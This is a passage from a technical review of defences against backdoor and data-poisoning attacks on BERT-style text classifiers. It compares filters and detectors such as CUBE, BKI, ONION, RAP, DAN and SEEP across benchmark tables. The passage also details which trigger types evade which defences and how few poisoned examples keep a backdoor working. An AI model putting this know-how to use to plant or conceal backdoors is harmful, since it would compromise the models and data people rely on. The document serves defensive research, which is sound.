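BadNet inserts a rare word at a random position, so the word has different neighbours each time and few pairs recur. The word after "when" also varies. But a fixed sentence contains the same pairs wherever the attacker puts it. This is probably also why BKI worked nearly as well with pairs as with single words in Chen and Dai's tests, which used only sentence triggers.

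He and colleagues also apply the formula to sentence structure. A parser turns each sentence into a tree, with the whole sentence at the root, smaller phrases along the branches, and the words at the ends. For each word, the filter records the path from the root to the word's part of speech, but not the word itself. One path runs from the root through a noun phrase and an adjective phrase to an adverb. The filter counts how often each path occurs with each label and computes z as before. In SynBkd, the opening clause produces similar paths whether it begins with "when" or "if".

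On AG News, the path version missed 8% of the SynBkd poison, while the word version missed 26%. The path version works poorly against BadNet, missing 67% of the poison on SST-2, because a word at a random position doesn't produce the same path every time. It also tends to delete many clean examples, because clean sentences share many paths with poisoned ones. He and colleagues combine the two versions by running one after the other (see the section on combining families).

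They did not test StyleBkd, but its paraphrases in biblical style should have a similar weakness, since words like "wherein" and "unto" are rare in ordinary film reviews.

### BFClass and the rest of the trigger

*BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) uses a four-step filter that combines label counts with ELECTRA's predictions of which words are out of place.

1. ELECTRA picks the most suspicious word in every training text.
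2. For each word, the filter counts how often ELECTRA picked it in texts with each label, and keeps the highest count.
3. It treats the word as a trigger if this count exceeds the number of poisoned texts that a backdoor with that word would need.
4. It deletes the texts in which ELECTRA picked a trigger. If a trigger occurs in any other text, the filter removes the word, runs the poisoned model again, and deletes the text if the prediction changes.

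The requirement in the third step comes from experiments in which Li, Mekala and colleagues measured how much poison different trigger words needed to reach an ASR of 90%. For BERT, they estimate a minimum of (0.15 + 0.092r)% of the training set, where r is the percentage of texts that contain the word. A common word needs more poison because it also appears in many of the clean texts used to train the model.

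This makes it possible to find common triggers without flagging every common word. In 42,500 IMDB reviews, ELECTRA picked "the" 713 times in reviews with the same label, far below the 3,679 that a backdoor using "the" would have needed. It picked "wrong", the actual trigger, 334 times, well above the 176 required for that word. In tests on IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp, BFClass identified every trigger without flagging any other word, and deleted at least 95% of the poisoned samples.

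All of those triggers were single words. BFClass did not lower the ASR on any of four datasets when Li, Wu and colleagues tested it against AddSent, with the trigger "I watched this 3D movie". They explain that BFClass considers only the most suspicious word in each text, for example "watched". Removing that word leaves "I this 3D movie", which can still activate the backdoor. The prediction then stays the same, so the check in the fourth step treats the text as clean. If the text remains in the training data, the retrained model can learn the rest of the sentence as a trigger.

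Part of this failure may come from how Li, Wu and colleagues ran the method. They describe BFClass as checking every suspected text, whereas the original deletes a text without a check if ELECTRA picked the trigger in it. But the same pattern appears with rare words. BFClass lowered the ASR by 87 percentage points on SST-2, where each text had one trigger word, but not at all on AG News and IMDB, where each text had three and five respectively. BKI avoids the problem because it deletes a text after finding one word of the trigger, without checking whether the other words still work.

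### What happens to genuine sentiment words

A word like "tedious" also decides predictions and occurs mostly with one label, so a defence that deletes words only because they are influential can delete it too. *IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) computes the gradient for each word, which measures how strongly a small change to the word's representation would affect the model's loss. BERT splits some words into pieces, and the simplest version of IMBERT deletes the three pieces with the largest gradients. It reduces "a sometimes tedious film" to "a film", which the model no longer classifies as negative. On SST-2, this version lowered the ASR for BadNet from 100% to 37% but also reduced clean accuracy by 16.6 percentage points.

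The final version uses the model's confidence to protect clean text. A backdoored model usually classifies a triggered text with such high confidence that the loss and all gradients are close to zero. IMBERT therefore deletes the top three pieces only if their gradients are below 1. The two pieces of "tedious" have gradients of 7.1 and 3.9, so they stay. The drop in clean accuracy shrank to one point, but the ASR for BadNet rose to 60%. The ASR was 19% for AddSent and 94% for SynBkd.

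AttDef also depends on its extra condition, the ELECTRA check. Without it, AttDef lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by 7.4 points instead of 1.8. The simplest filters and detectors in this family thus wrongly flag as triggers the words that a good classifier ought to use.

A more direct way to tell triggers from ordinary words is to add the word to other texts. "Tedious" makes a negative prediction more likely, but enough praise can outweigh it, whereas a trigger should give almost any text the target label. Li, Mekala and colleagues added each word in the vocabulary to 100 random texts. They found all the triggers, but on IMDB only 6% of the flagged words were triggers. They suspect that many ordinary words shared pieces with the triggers. The search also took 220 minutes, compared with 26 for BFClass.

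### Testing repeated words, structures and styles

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, narrow the candidates to elements that recur in the training data. Their filter, Bad Memorization Cleanser (BMC), searches for words, phrases, sentences, syntactic structures and styles that occur in more than a chosen share of the examples. It then adds each candidate to texts that don't contain it, or rewrites the texts if the candidate is a structure or style, and runs the altered texts through a model trained on the suspect data. If the model gives the same label to enough of them, BMC deletes every training example that contains the candidate. The defender then trains a new model on the rest.

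The word "the" is a candidate because it is common, but adding it rarely changes a prediction, so it passes the second test. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested BMC on SST-2, HSOL and AG News with BadNet, AddSent, SynBkd and StyleBkd, using BERT and three related models. BMC reduced the average ASR by a factor of 8.3 and clean accuracy by 0.85%.

They conclude that repeated elements are necessary for a successful backdoor. Their proof shows that an upper bound on the model's error in learning to respond to the trigger falls as the trigger becomes more frequent in the training data. This helps explain why frequent triggers work, but it doesn't rule out learning from a few examples. BMC also measures frequency as a share of the dataset, so in a large dataset a trigger can fall below the threshold while the backdoor still works.

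Other recent defences adapt these ideas to large language models. *SLIP* (2025) is for models that users can reach only through an interface. It has the model score how closely a phrase matches each label, and removes phrases with suspicious scores. When a model writes free text, there may be no labels to count, so *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies TF-IDF to the responses in the training data, where poisoned examples form compact clusters.

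## The families compared as filters of training data

Designers tested most of the filters described so far on poison they had made themselves, so the results are hard to compare. Two benchmarks compare methods from different families on the same poisoned data. Cui and colleagues published one with OpenBackdoor in 2022, and He and colleagues the other in 2023. Both apply a defence to the training set, train BERT on the result and measure the attack success rate (ASR) on the new model. Clustering was the best method in the first benchmark but failed on two of the four datasets in the second.

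### OpenBackdoor's benchmark

Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of SST-2, HSOL and AG News with mixed-label examples. On SST-2 that is 692 of 6,920 reviews. CUBE and BKI were made for training data, but ONION, STRIP and RAP normally inspect incoming text, so they had to be adapted. ONION deletes suspicious words from every training example, while STRIP and RAP delete the examples they flag. For comparison, the benchmark includes perfect removal, which deletes every poisoned example and no clean ones. The table gives the ASR on SST-2 in per cent.

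| Filter | Family | BadNet | AddSent | SynBkd | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 77.3 |
| CUBE | Clustering | 15.9 | 24.0 | 45.6 | 22.4 |
| ONION | Perplexity | 29.9 | 49.8 | 89.3 | 83.4 |
| BKI | Keywords | 15.8 | 33.6 | 88.5 | 81.6 |
| STRIP | Perturbation | 99.8 | 28.6 | 88.7 | 83.5 |
| RAP | Perturbation | 90.8 | 27.2 | 93.4 | 84.8 |
| Perfect removal | – | 12.3 | 15.4 | 32.5 | 29.0 |

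CUBE is the only method that helps against the rewriting triggers. Other methods come closer to CUBE against the insertion triggers. BKI and CUBE differ by one review out of 912 on BadNet, and RAP and STRIP are within five points of CUBE on AddSent.

Small gaps in this table mean little. CUBE's ASR for StyleBkd is 6.6 points lower than that of perfect removal, even though perfect removal leaves no poison in the training data. The gap must come from chance differences between training runs or from the clean reviews that CUBE also deleted. By comparison, the gaps between CUBE, RAP and STRIP on AddSent are too small to rank them.

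The other four methods all raised the ASR for SynBkd and StyleBkd. Part of this may be chance too, but a filter that deletes a larger proportion of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones increases the poisoned share of the remaining data.

CUBE's lead is much larger on the other two datasets. The table compares CUBE with the best of the other four methods in each case.

| Dataset | Filter | BadNet | AddSent | SynBkd | StyleBkd |
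|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | CUBE | 100.0 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 5.9 |
| HSOL | Best of the other four | 43.4 (ONION) | 100.0 (all) | 97.1 (ONION) | 66.9 (ONION) |
| HSOL | Perfect removal | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| AG News | CUBE | 0.7 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| AG News | Best of the other four | 93.7 (BKI) | 100.0 (all) | 93.4 (ONION) | 76.5 (RAP) |
| AG News | Perfect removal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

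In nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and trigger, CUBE comes within four points of perfect removal or does better. But it leaves BadNet's ASR on HSOL at 100%, even though BadNet is usually the easiest trigger to find and CUBE deals with the three harder ones on the same dataset. Perhaps the posts with rare words ended up in the largest cluster, which CUBE keeps. The 100% ASR contradicts the paper's statement that CUBE consistently outperforms the other methods on every dataset and trigger, since ONION lowered the same ASR to 43%.

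The good results of STRIP and RAP against AddSent on SST-2 don't carry over to the other datasets either. Both leave the attack's success rate at 100% on HSOL and AG News. BKI's success against BadNet is also limited to SST-2.

Some filters did more damage than the poison. After RAP filtered an unpoisoned AG News, the model trained on the rest had an accuracy of 25.1%, about what guessing among four labels would give. CUBE did less damage. On AG News with the rewriting triggers, clean accuracy was about 87.5% after CUBE's filtering, compared with 91% after perfect removal of the poisoned examples.

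### How fair the comparison is

CUBE had a better encoder than its rivals. Cui and colleagues computed its representations with RoBERTa-base, a later model of similar size to BERT with more pretraining, and chose it specifically to help with syntactic and style triggers. BKI, STRIP and RAP used a BERT model trained on the poisoned data. The benchmark doesn't include CUBE with BERT, so it can't show how much of CUBE's lead on SynBkd and StyleBkd comes from the encoder.

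The adapted methods also lost some of their strengths. ONION normally cleans the text that the attacker submits, but here it cleans only the training data. It also deletes words and keeps the examples, so when it removes "mn" from a negative review that the attacker labelled "positive", the wrong label stays in the dataset. With mixed-label poisoning on SST-2, about half of the 692 poisoned reviews have wrong labels. STRIP relies on the classifier making uncertain predictions on scrambled clean text, but here the classifier is tested on reviews it was trained on, where models tend to be most confident.

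The results are therefore better evidence of how these three methods work as filters than of the ideas behind them. Later papers have kept the same adaptations. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared their own training-time defence, BTU, with OpenBackdoor's training-time versions of ONION, RAP and STRIP.

BTU is a keyword method that also works on rewriting triggers, which BKI could not handle. It trains only the word embeddings and looks for the ones that change most. On SST-2 with BadNet, the trigger words' embeddings moved about 0.1 further than those of ordinary words. When the whole model was trained, the difference was only about 0.01. BTU then replaces the most-changed parts of the suspicious embeddings with values from a meaningless padding token, and fine-tunes the model on a little clean data. It lowered the ASR for BadNet and AddSent to below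 10% on SST-2, OLID and AG News. Jiang and colleagues say it works against SynBkd and StyleBkd because the backdoors rely on particular words such as "when" and "if", which also reveal SynBkd in simple word counts.

### Four datasets with 20% poison

He and colleagues poisoned 20% of SST-2, OLID, AG News and QNLI. In QNLI, the classifier has to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They compared their z-score filter with spectral signatures (which they call PCA), activation clustering, DAN and ONION. The z-score results below are for the version that filters first by sentence structure and then by words.

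Clustering and DAN group or rank the examples but don't determine how many to delete. He et al. made every competing filter delete as many examples as the z-score filter did, between 19% and 44% of the dataset. In each table cell, the first number is the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of poison that the filter missed, and the second is the ASR after retraining. The last column gives the ASR of a model trained without poison.

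| Dataset | Trigger | Clustering | DAN | z-scores | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BadNet | 7.7 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 9.4 | 0.0 / 9.0 | 9.0 |
| SST-2 | AddSent | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.1 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 3.4 | 2.9 |
| SST-2 | SynBkd | 0.7 / 24.6 | 80.9 / 95.6 | 0.5 / 29.7 | 16.9 |
| OLID | BadNet | 100.0 / 100.0 | 1.1 / 33.3 | 0.0 / 32.8 | 32.6 |
| OLID | AddSent | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.3 / 40.0 | 0.0 / 37.1 | 38.5 |
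| OLID | SynBkd | 25.0 / 99.4 | 0.2 / 59.3 | 1.2 / 59.3 | 59.0 |
| AG News | BadNet | 99.4 / 100.0 | 1.1 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.6 |
| AG News | AddSent | 100.0 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.7 |
| AG News | SynBkd | 99.2 / 99.9 | 1.1 / 5.8 | 7.2 / 99.5 | 4.1 |
| QNLI | BadNet | 0.0 / 6.4 | 0.0 / 4.4 | 0.0 / 5.6 | 5.4 |
| QNLI | AddSent | 31.5 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 5.2 | 4.2 |
| QNLI | SynBkd | 2.6 / 35.3 | 2.4 / 20.6 | 0.5 / 19.1 | 3.9 |

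Spectral signatures did no better than chance, evidently because the direction in which the representations vary most was unrelated to the poison. A filter that deletes a random third of the dataset removes a third of the poison and a third of the clean examples, so its FAR and its false rejection rate (FRR) add up to 100%. For spectral signatures, the sum was between 99% and 102% in all twelve cases. On SST-2 with BadNet, for instance, the filter missed 66.2% of the poison and deleted 33.4% of the clean reviews.

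ONION left the ASR between 94% and 100% in every test, even for BadNet on SST-2, where it had lowered the ASR to 29.9% in OpenBackdoor's benchmark. The amount of poison may explain the difference. In the original tests on incoming text, ONION deleted the BadNet trigger from 76% of SST-2 reviews. If it does equally well on training data, it leaves about 170 triggered reviews in OpenBackdoor's version of SST-2 but more than 3,000 in He and colleagues' version, which is ten times as large and has twice the poison rate. Zhai and colleagues also found that ONION works less well as the poison rate rises, because it misses more triggers.

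Ranking whole sentences by perplexity can be a poor way to filter training data. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), where the trigger was a single rare word, only 3 of the 100 sentences with the highest perplexity were poisoned.

DAN and the z-score filter both did well, but DAN relied on clean validation texts, which the z-score filter does not need, and was allowed to delete a large part of the dataset. A year later, the same group repeated the experiment with smaller deletion quotas in *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024). On SST-2, DAN's FAR rose from 0.2% to 13.1% for BadNet and from 0.1% to 12.3% for AddSent, and the ASR for both attacks returned to 100%. For clustering, the FAR for BadNet on SST-2 rose from 7.7% to 43.8%. The researchers point out that a real defender would not know how many examples to delete.

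Deleting many clean examples did surprisingly little harm in the 2023 benchmark. The z-score filter removed 33% to 40% of SST-2, and the retrained models still classified about 92% of clean reviews correctly. Clustering did more harm on AG News, where clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 85.4% under the BadNet attack.

### Why clustering works in one benchmark and fails in the other

AG News is the clearest case because both benchmarks use the same 108,000 articles. CUBE lowered the ASR for BadNet, AddSent and SynBkd to about the level of perfect removal. Activation clustering missed at least 99% of the poison for all three triggers.

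Activation clustering deleted between 32% and 47% of the clean articles and almost none of the poisoned ones. Deleting as many articles at random would have caught far more poison. The poisoned articles must therefore have stayed together in one cluster, apart from much of the clean text, and the filter deleted the wrong cluster. The same happened on OLID with the two insertion triggers.

One possible reason is that the poison was no longer a clear minority. AG News has 27,000 articles per label, and He and colleagues use "sports" as the target label. At a poison rate of 20%, the attacker alters 21,600 articles. These make up 44% of the 48,600 "sports" articles if they all come from the other three labels, or half if the attacker picks them evenly from all four. In OpenBackdoor's benchmark, with 10% mixed-label poison, the share is 31%. If clustering splits the real sports articles in two,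 a poisoned group of 44% could easily be larger than either part, and a filter that deletes smaller clusters would then keep it.

This is only a hypothesis, and the published figures are evidence against it. In the AddSent version of AG News, the z-score filter deleted 27,960 articles, including all the poison and 16.6% of the clean articles. With 21,600 poisoned articles, it would have deleted almost 36,000. Both these figures and those in *SEEP* for the same dataset are consistent with about 12,000 poisoned articles. If that number is right, the poison made up about 31% of "sports", as in OpenBackdoor's benchmark. The hypothesis doesn't explain the OLID results either. If the two labels were equally common, at a 20% poison rate the poison would make up about 29% of the target label on both OLID and SST-2, yet clustering caught most of it on SST-2 and none of the insertion triggers on OLID.

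The encoder might also explain the difference, since CUBE used RoBERTa and activation clustering used BERT. But SEEP, the filter the 2024 paper is named after, also uses the last layer of BERT and missed at most 0.25% of the poison from these three triggers on AG News, so BERT's representations did contain the information needed to detect it.

SEEP trains a model on the suspect data for several epochs (passes through the dataset) and records the probability p that the model gives to each example's label. Backdoored models are extremely confident about triggered texts, so SEEP averages 1/(1 − p) over the epochs, which exaggerates small differences near certainty. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, raises the value from 100 to 1,000. The 1% of examples with the highest averages become seeds. SEEP then adds each seed's five nearest neighbours in the representation space, then their neighbours,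 and so on, until the new examples lie in regions where the seeds are sparse. It deletes everything it has collected. SEEP doesn't need clean text or a preset quota of examples to delete.

The clustering step is therefore the most likely cause. K-means always divides a label's examples into two clusters, and *SEEP* reports that poisoned AG News articles are more isolated from one another than the poisoned examples in other datasets. Two clusters may be too few to capture both several small groups of poison and several kinds of sports news. CUBE's algorithm can form any number of clusters, and CUBE deletes all but the largest, so it doesn't matter if the poison is scattered. However, neither benchmark changes one component at a time, so the encoder, the amount of poison and the training schedule could also contribute.

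Each of these comparisons also favours the method its authors proposed. Cui and colleagues designed CUBE, and He and colleagues designed the z-score filter and SEEP. They chose the z-score threshold after preliminary experiments and tuned SEEP's settings on BadNet with SST-2, so the results on that combination are the least informative.

### When removing 97% of the poison changes nothing

Activation clustering removed 97.5% of the AddSent poison from SST-2, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%. About 340 of the roughly 13,500 poisoned reviews remained, making up about 0.8% of the filtered dataset, and BERT learned the backdoor from them as reliably as from the full set.

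Multiplying each FAR by the number of poisoned reviews gives the number that the filter misses, and a rough idea of how many missed reviews are too many. All the rows below are for SST-2 with a 20% poison rate.

| Trigger | Filter | Poison missed | Reviews left | ASR | ASR of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | DAN | 0.1% | 13 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| BadNet | DAN | 0.2% | 27 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
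| SynBkd | Clustering | 0.7% | 94 | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| SynBkd | z-scores for words | 1.2% | 160 | 37.3% | 16.9% |
| AddSent | Clustering | 2.5% | 340 | 100.0% | 2.9% |
| BadNet | Clustering | 7.7% | 1,040 | 100.0% | 9.0% |

The AddSent backdoor needs somewhere between 13 and 340 poisoned reviews to survive filtering. About a hundred SynBkd reviews have a partial effect. Results on other datasets are consistent with this. On AG News, the z-score filter caught 92.8% of the SynBkd poison, but the ASR was still 99.5%. On OLID, DAN, with its smaller quota in the *SEEP* experiments, left 3.9% of the AddSent poison, fewer than a hundred tweets, and the ASR was 97.9%.

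Tests of the word filter by He and colleagues at different poison rates show that the number of missed examples is more informative than the share. On SST-2 with SynBkd, the filter missed about 115 poisoned reviews at a 1% poison rate and about 160 at a 20% rate. The ASRs were nearly the same, at 38.2% and 37.3%, even though the FAR was 17.1% at the lower rate and 1.2% at the higher. On QNLI the FARs were almost equal, at 0.4% and 0.5%, but the ASR was 4.4% when the filter missed about 4 examples and 19.6% when it missed about 100.

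The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs also depends on which model the defender trains. He and colleagues trained four models on the same QNLI data, in which their z-score filter had missed 0.5% of the SynBkd poison. The ASR was 19.1% for BERT-base and 15.5% for BERT-large, but 60.3% for RoBERTa-base and 51.7% for RoBERTa-large. On SST-2, the four models' ASRs were within seven points of one another. A filter that is good enough for BERT may therefore fail with a stronger model, even though the filter itself doesn't use that model.

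It also matters which examples a filter misses. *SEEP* includes a fourth attack, LWS, which replaces several words in a text with synonyms. SEEP missed 9.5% of the LWS poison on SST-2, or nearly 1,300 reviews, but the ASR fell from 97.7% to 29.4%, not far above the 22.4% of a clean model. Without any filter, about 670 LWS reviews were enough for an ASR of 83.9%, so the 1,300 that SEEP missed can't have been typical. SEEP looks for texts that resemble those the model was most confident about, so it may mainly miss those whose synonyms form only a weak trigger. FAR counts every missed review equally, however strong its trigger.

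Filters for other kinds of data have the same problem. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter that can remove 99% of the poisoned recordings and still leave 54, when a few dozen were enough to raise the attack success rate (ASR) sharply. *TraceGuard* (2026) analyses a case in which a filter for multimodal data failed. Removing only the poison that the filter had detected left an ASR of 79%, while removing all the poison left 1.6%. The filter itself left an ASR of 92%, which was higher than 79% because it had also deleted clean examples. Deleting clean examples can evidently help an attacker as well as lower clean accuracy.

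### Lower poison rates

Over much of the range of poison rates, clustering and DAN protect less well against an attack with less poison, which defenders might not expect. He and colleagues repeated the SynBkd experiment on QNLI at four poison rates. Each cell again gives the share of poison the filter missed and the ASR afterwards. The z-scores are for words only.

| Poison rate | ASR without a filter | Clustering | DAN | z-scores for words |
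|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.1 | 99.3 / 87.0 | 71.8 / 83.8 | 0.4 / 4.4 |
| 5% | 96.1 | 100.0 / 96.2 | 74.8 / 96.4 | 0.7 / 5.3 |
| 10% | 98.0 | 24.7 / 97.3 | 40.2 / 97.5 | 0.5 / 7.2 |
| 20% | 99.1 | 2.6 / 35.3 | 2.4 / 20.6 | 0.5 / 19.6 |

Poisoning 5% of the data instead of 20% lowers the ASR by only three points when there is no filter, but clustering then detects almost none of the poison. A group that small probably can't determine where k-means splits a label. At 10%, clustering detects three quarters of the poison, but the remaining 2,500 or so examples still keep the ASR above 97%.

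DAN's failure at 1% is harder to explain, because DAN measures distance from clean text and doesn't need the poison to form a large group. The quota is unlikely to be the reason. At that rate the word filter deleted 20.6% of the clean examples, so DAN could presumably delete about 20,000 examples to find 1,000 poisoned ones. Perhaps a model that has seen less poison represents triggered texts more like clean ones, although it already gives most of them the target label.

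The z-scores are much steadier in this experiment. However, their FRR and FAR at 5% and 10% are identical to those that the paper reports for SST-2 at the same rates, so one set may be a copying error. The strong result also depends on the size of the dataset. Even 1% of QNLI is 1,000 examples, well above the few hundred that a word needs to reach the filter's threshold. In OpenBackdoor's version of SST-2, 1% would be only 69 reviews, too few to reach the threshold.

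CUBE has a similar weakness at low poison rates. Cui and colleagues tested it only at a poison rate of 10%. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested it on SST-2 at 0.3% for dirty-label attacks and 3% for clean-label ones. CUBE lowered the ASR of one attack from 53% to 48% and of another from 96% to 92%. This may be because a few poisoned reviews don't form a cluster of their own.

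SEEP was more effective. With LWS on SST-2, its ASR was between 18% and 29% at all four poison rates, while DAN's was 76% at a 1% rate and above 92% at the others. On QNLI, SEEP's ASR was 30% at a 1% rate and between 14% and 16% at higher rates. But SEEP takes 1% of the dataset as seeds, so if the attacker poisons less than 1%, some of the seeds must be clean, and the search will spread from them to other clean examples. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), which selects a subset of the data that should be safe to train on, reports results comparable to SEEP's on BERT. Its tests used the trigger "cf" in 5% of the examples, which is above the rates at which SEEP has this problem.

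### How much poison an attacker needs

In recent work, the minimum poison rate an attack needs varies with the trigger, the dataset and the labels. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) measured the ASR of a clean-label version of StyleBkd at poison rates from 0.5% to 10%. On IMDB, the ASR was close to 100% at a poison rate of 1% or 2%. On a hate speech dataset, it rose from zero to only about 60% over the whole range.

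For generative models, Souly and colleagues found that increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples an attack needed. If the same holds for classifiers, a defender with a large dataset needs a much lower FAR than one with a small dataset and the same poison rate. For example, if 100 poisoned examples are enough for a backdoor, a filter must miss fewer than 100. When the attacker poisons 10% of the data, that limit is about 14% of the poison in a dataset of 7,000 examples and 1% in a dataset of 100,000.

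Clean data can even make a fixed amount of poison more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with two language models and a small classifier of handwritten digits. For the classifier, they added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labelled only 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never labelled unpatched images as 7.

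They explain that every 0 to 4 in the first dataset has a patch and the label 7, so either the digit or the patch could account for the label. In the added images, the digits appear without the patch and don't have that label, which leaves the patch as the explanation. In the benchmarks above, most clean examples from the attacked labels remain in the dataset, so a text classifier is trained with this kind of contrast from the start.

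Clarke and colleagues also found that a backdoor requires some minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them. But their result means that a defender checking a filter can't conclude that a batch of suspicious examples is harmless after finding no backdoor in a model trained only on that batch. The same examples may create a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

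## The families compared as detectors of incoming text

A detector has to classify each incoming text on its own, so it cannot use clustering. DAN and NAS instead compare the text's representation with those of a small set of clean texts. ONION, STRIP and RAP were designed for this task. Three studies compare several of these methods on BERT.

| Study | Attacks | Datasets | Methods | Main score |
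|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues (2022) | BadNet, AddSent, SynBkd, StyleBkd | SST-2, HSOL, AG News | ONION, STRIP, RAP | ASR |
| Chen and colleagues (2022) | BadNet, AddSent, RIPPLES, LWP, EP, DFEP | SST-2, IMDB, Twitter | ONION, STRIP, RAP, DAN | FAR at 5% FRR |
| Yi and colleagues (2024) | BadNet, AddSent, SynBkd, StyleBkd | SST-2, Yelp, HSOL, AG News | STRIP, RAP, DAN, NAS | AUROC |

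In the second and third studies, the best-performing methods (DAN and NAS) were the researchers' own. Cui and colleagues did not propose a new detector, but three of the six researchers had helped to develop ONION.

### OpenBackdoor's results

Cui and colleagues added the trigger to every test text outside the target class, then mixed these texts with all the clean test texts. The table shows attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy on SST-2, in per cent.

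| Defence | BadNet | AddSent | SynBkd | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 / 91.2 | 100.0 / 91.2 | 86.1 / 90.8 | 77.3 / 90.3 |
| ONION | 20.5 / 86.7 | 95.5 / 87.3 | 92.7 / 84.0 | 82.6 / 84.2 |
| STRIP | 94.1 / 87.4 | 97.5 / 89.0 | 86.4 / 89.0 | 78.4 / 90.3 |
| RAP | 91.0 / 88.7 | 45.9 / 65.8 | 31.6 / 88.7 | 52.1 / 52.0 |

ONION worked against BadNet but failed against almost every other attack. It did somewhat better against AddSent on AG News, with an ASR of 71.5%. This fits the perplexity measurements, in which AddSent's trigger sentence made AG News articles less fluent but SST-2 reviews more fluent.

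STRIP caught at most 7% of the triggered texts for any trigger and dataset, while rejecting 1% to 6% of the clean ones. Flagging texts at random would have worked about as well. The ASRs for SynBkd and StyleBkd are slightly higher with STRIP than without a defence. A detector that only rejects texts cannot raise the ASR, so the rows probably come from separately trained models, and differences of about a percentage point are not meaningful.

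RAP's results are harder to interpret because two tables in the same paper conflict on SynBkd. For SST-2, one table reports that RAP lowers the ASR to 31.6% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the other gives a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 97%. Without a defence, the model gave 86% of the triggered texts the target label, so if RAP let 97% of those texts through, the ASR could not be below 83%. The figures for HSOL conflict in the same way, with an ASR of 3.4% and a FAR of 54%. The two tables agree for the other three triggers. RAP's apparent success against SynBkd on SST-2 and HSOL therefore can't be used as evidence.

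For other triggers, RAP often caught triggered texts only by rejecting a large share of clean texts too. On AG News, it missed 1% of the AddSent articles but rejected 75% of the clean ones, which left a clean accuracy of 24%.

### DAN against six insertion attacks

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the detectors' average false rejection rates (FRRs) were between 4.7% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%, so it is reasonable to compare their false acceptance rates (FARs). The table gives each detector's average FAR over the six attacks, in per cent.

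| Dataset | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.4 | 39.5 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| IMDB | 27.2 | 25.1 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Twitter | 36.5 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 9.5 |

The miss rates behind these averages vary widely between attacks. On SST-2, RAP missed 0.6% of the BadNet texts but 43.6% of the AddSent texts, and AddSent alone accounts for more than three quarters of RAP's average. ONION missed about 17% of the texts with one rare trigger word, more than 40% of those with two (RIPPLES and LWP), and every AddSent text. When a text has two odd words, deleting one leaves the other in place, so the perplexity falls less.

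STRIP missed 98% of the BadNet texts on SST-2 but only 3.8% on Twitter. Both times it replaced 5% of the words, which is about one word in texts this short. With so little changed, the score mostly reflects how confident the classifier was about the original text. STRIP therefore works only if the backdoored model is more confident about triggered texts than about clean ones, which may have been true on Twitter but not on SST-2.

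DAN's lead grew when the user fine-tuned the downloaded model. For models poisoned on Yelp reviews and then fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data, the average FAR over five attacks was 79.1% for RAP, 76.9% for STRIP, 45.2% for ONION and 0.0% for DAN. (The paper lists ONION's average as 56.5%, but its five results average 45.2%.) Fine-tuning barely changed ONION's FAR for any single attack, because ONION scores words with GPT-2 and doesn't use the classifier. Its average is higher here mainly because this test leaves out BadNet, one of the attacks it detects best.

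Chen and colleagues, who designed DAN, also tested it on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two other models of roughly BERT's size. DAN's average FAR was 1.1% on RoBERTa and 9.8% on DeBERTa, compared with 23.5% and 25.5% for RAP. But on DeBERTa, DAN missed 44.9% of the AddSent texts, which use a fixed sentence as the trigger.

All six attacks insert words or sentences. The study therefore provides no evidence about SynBkd or StyleBkd.

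### BadActs and the rewriting triggers

Yi and colleagues tested detectors on two insertion and two rewriting triggers, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over their four datasets.

| Trigger | STRIP | RAP | DAN | NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 53.5 | 66.1 | 88.0 | 97.5 |
| AddSent | 51.7 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 97.8 |
| SynBkd | 50.7 | 55.8 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
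| StyleBkd | 51.7 | 51.5 | 90.7 | 96.1 |
| All four | 51.9 | 62.0 | 86.1 | 95.8 |

STRIP was close to chance for every trigger, and RAP was close to chance for the rewriting triggers. NAS had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 combinations of trigger and dataset. DAN had the highest in the other three, which were BadNet and StyleBkd on AG News, and SynBkd on HSOL.

DAN did better on both rewriting triggers than on AddSent, even though models learn a fixed sentence most reliably. This suggests that DAN partly detects the unusual wording of the paraphrases rather than the backdoor.

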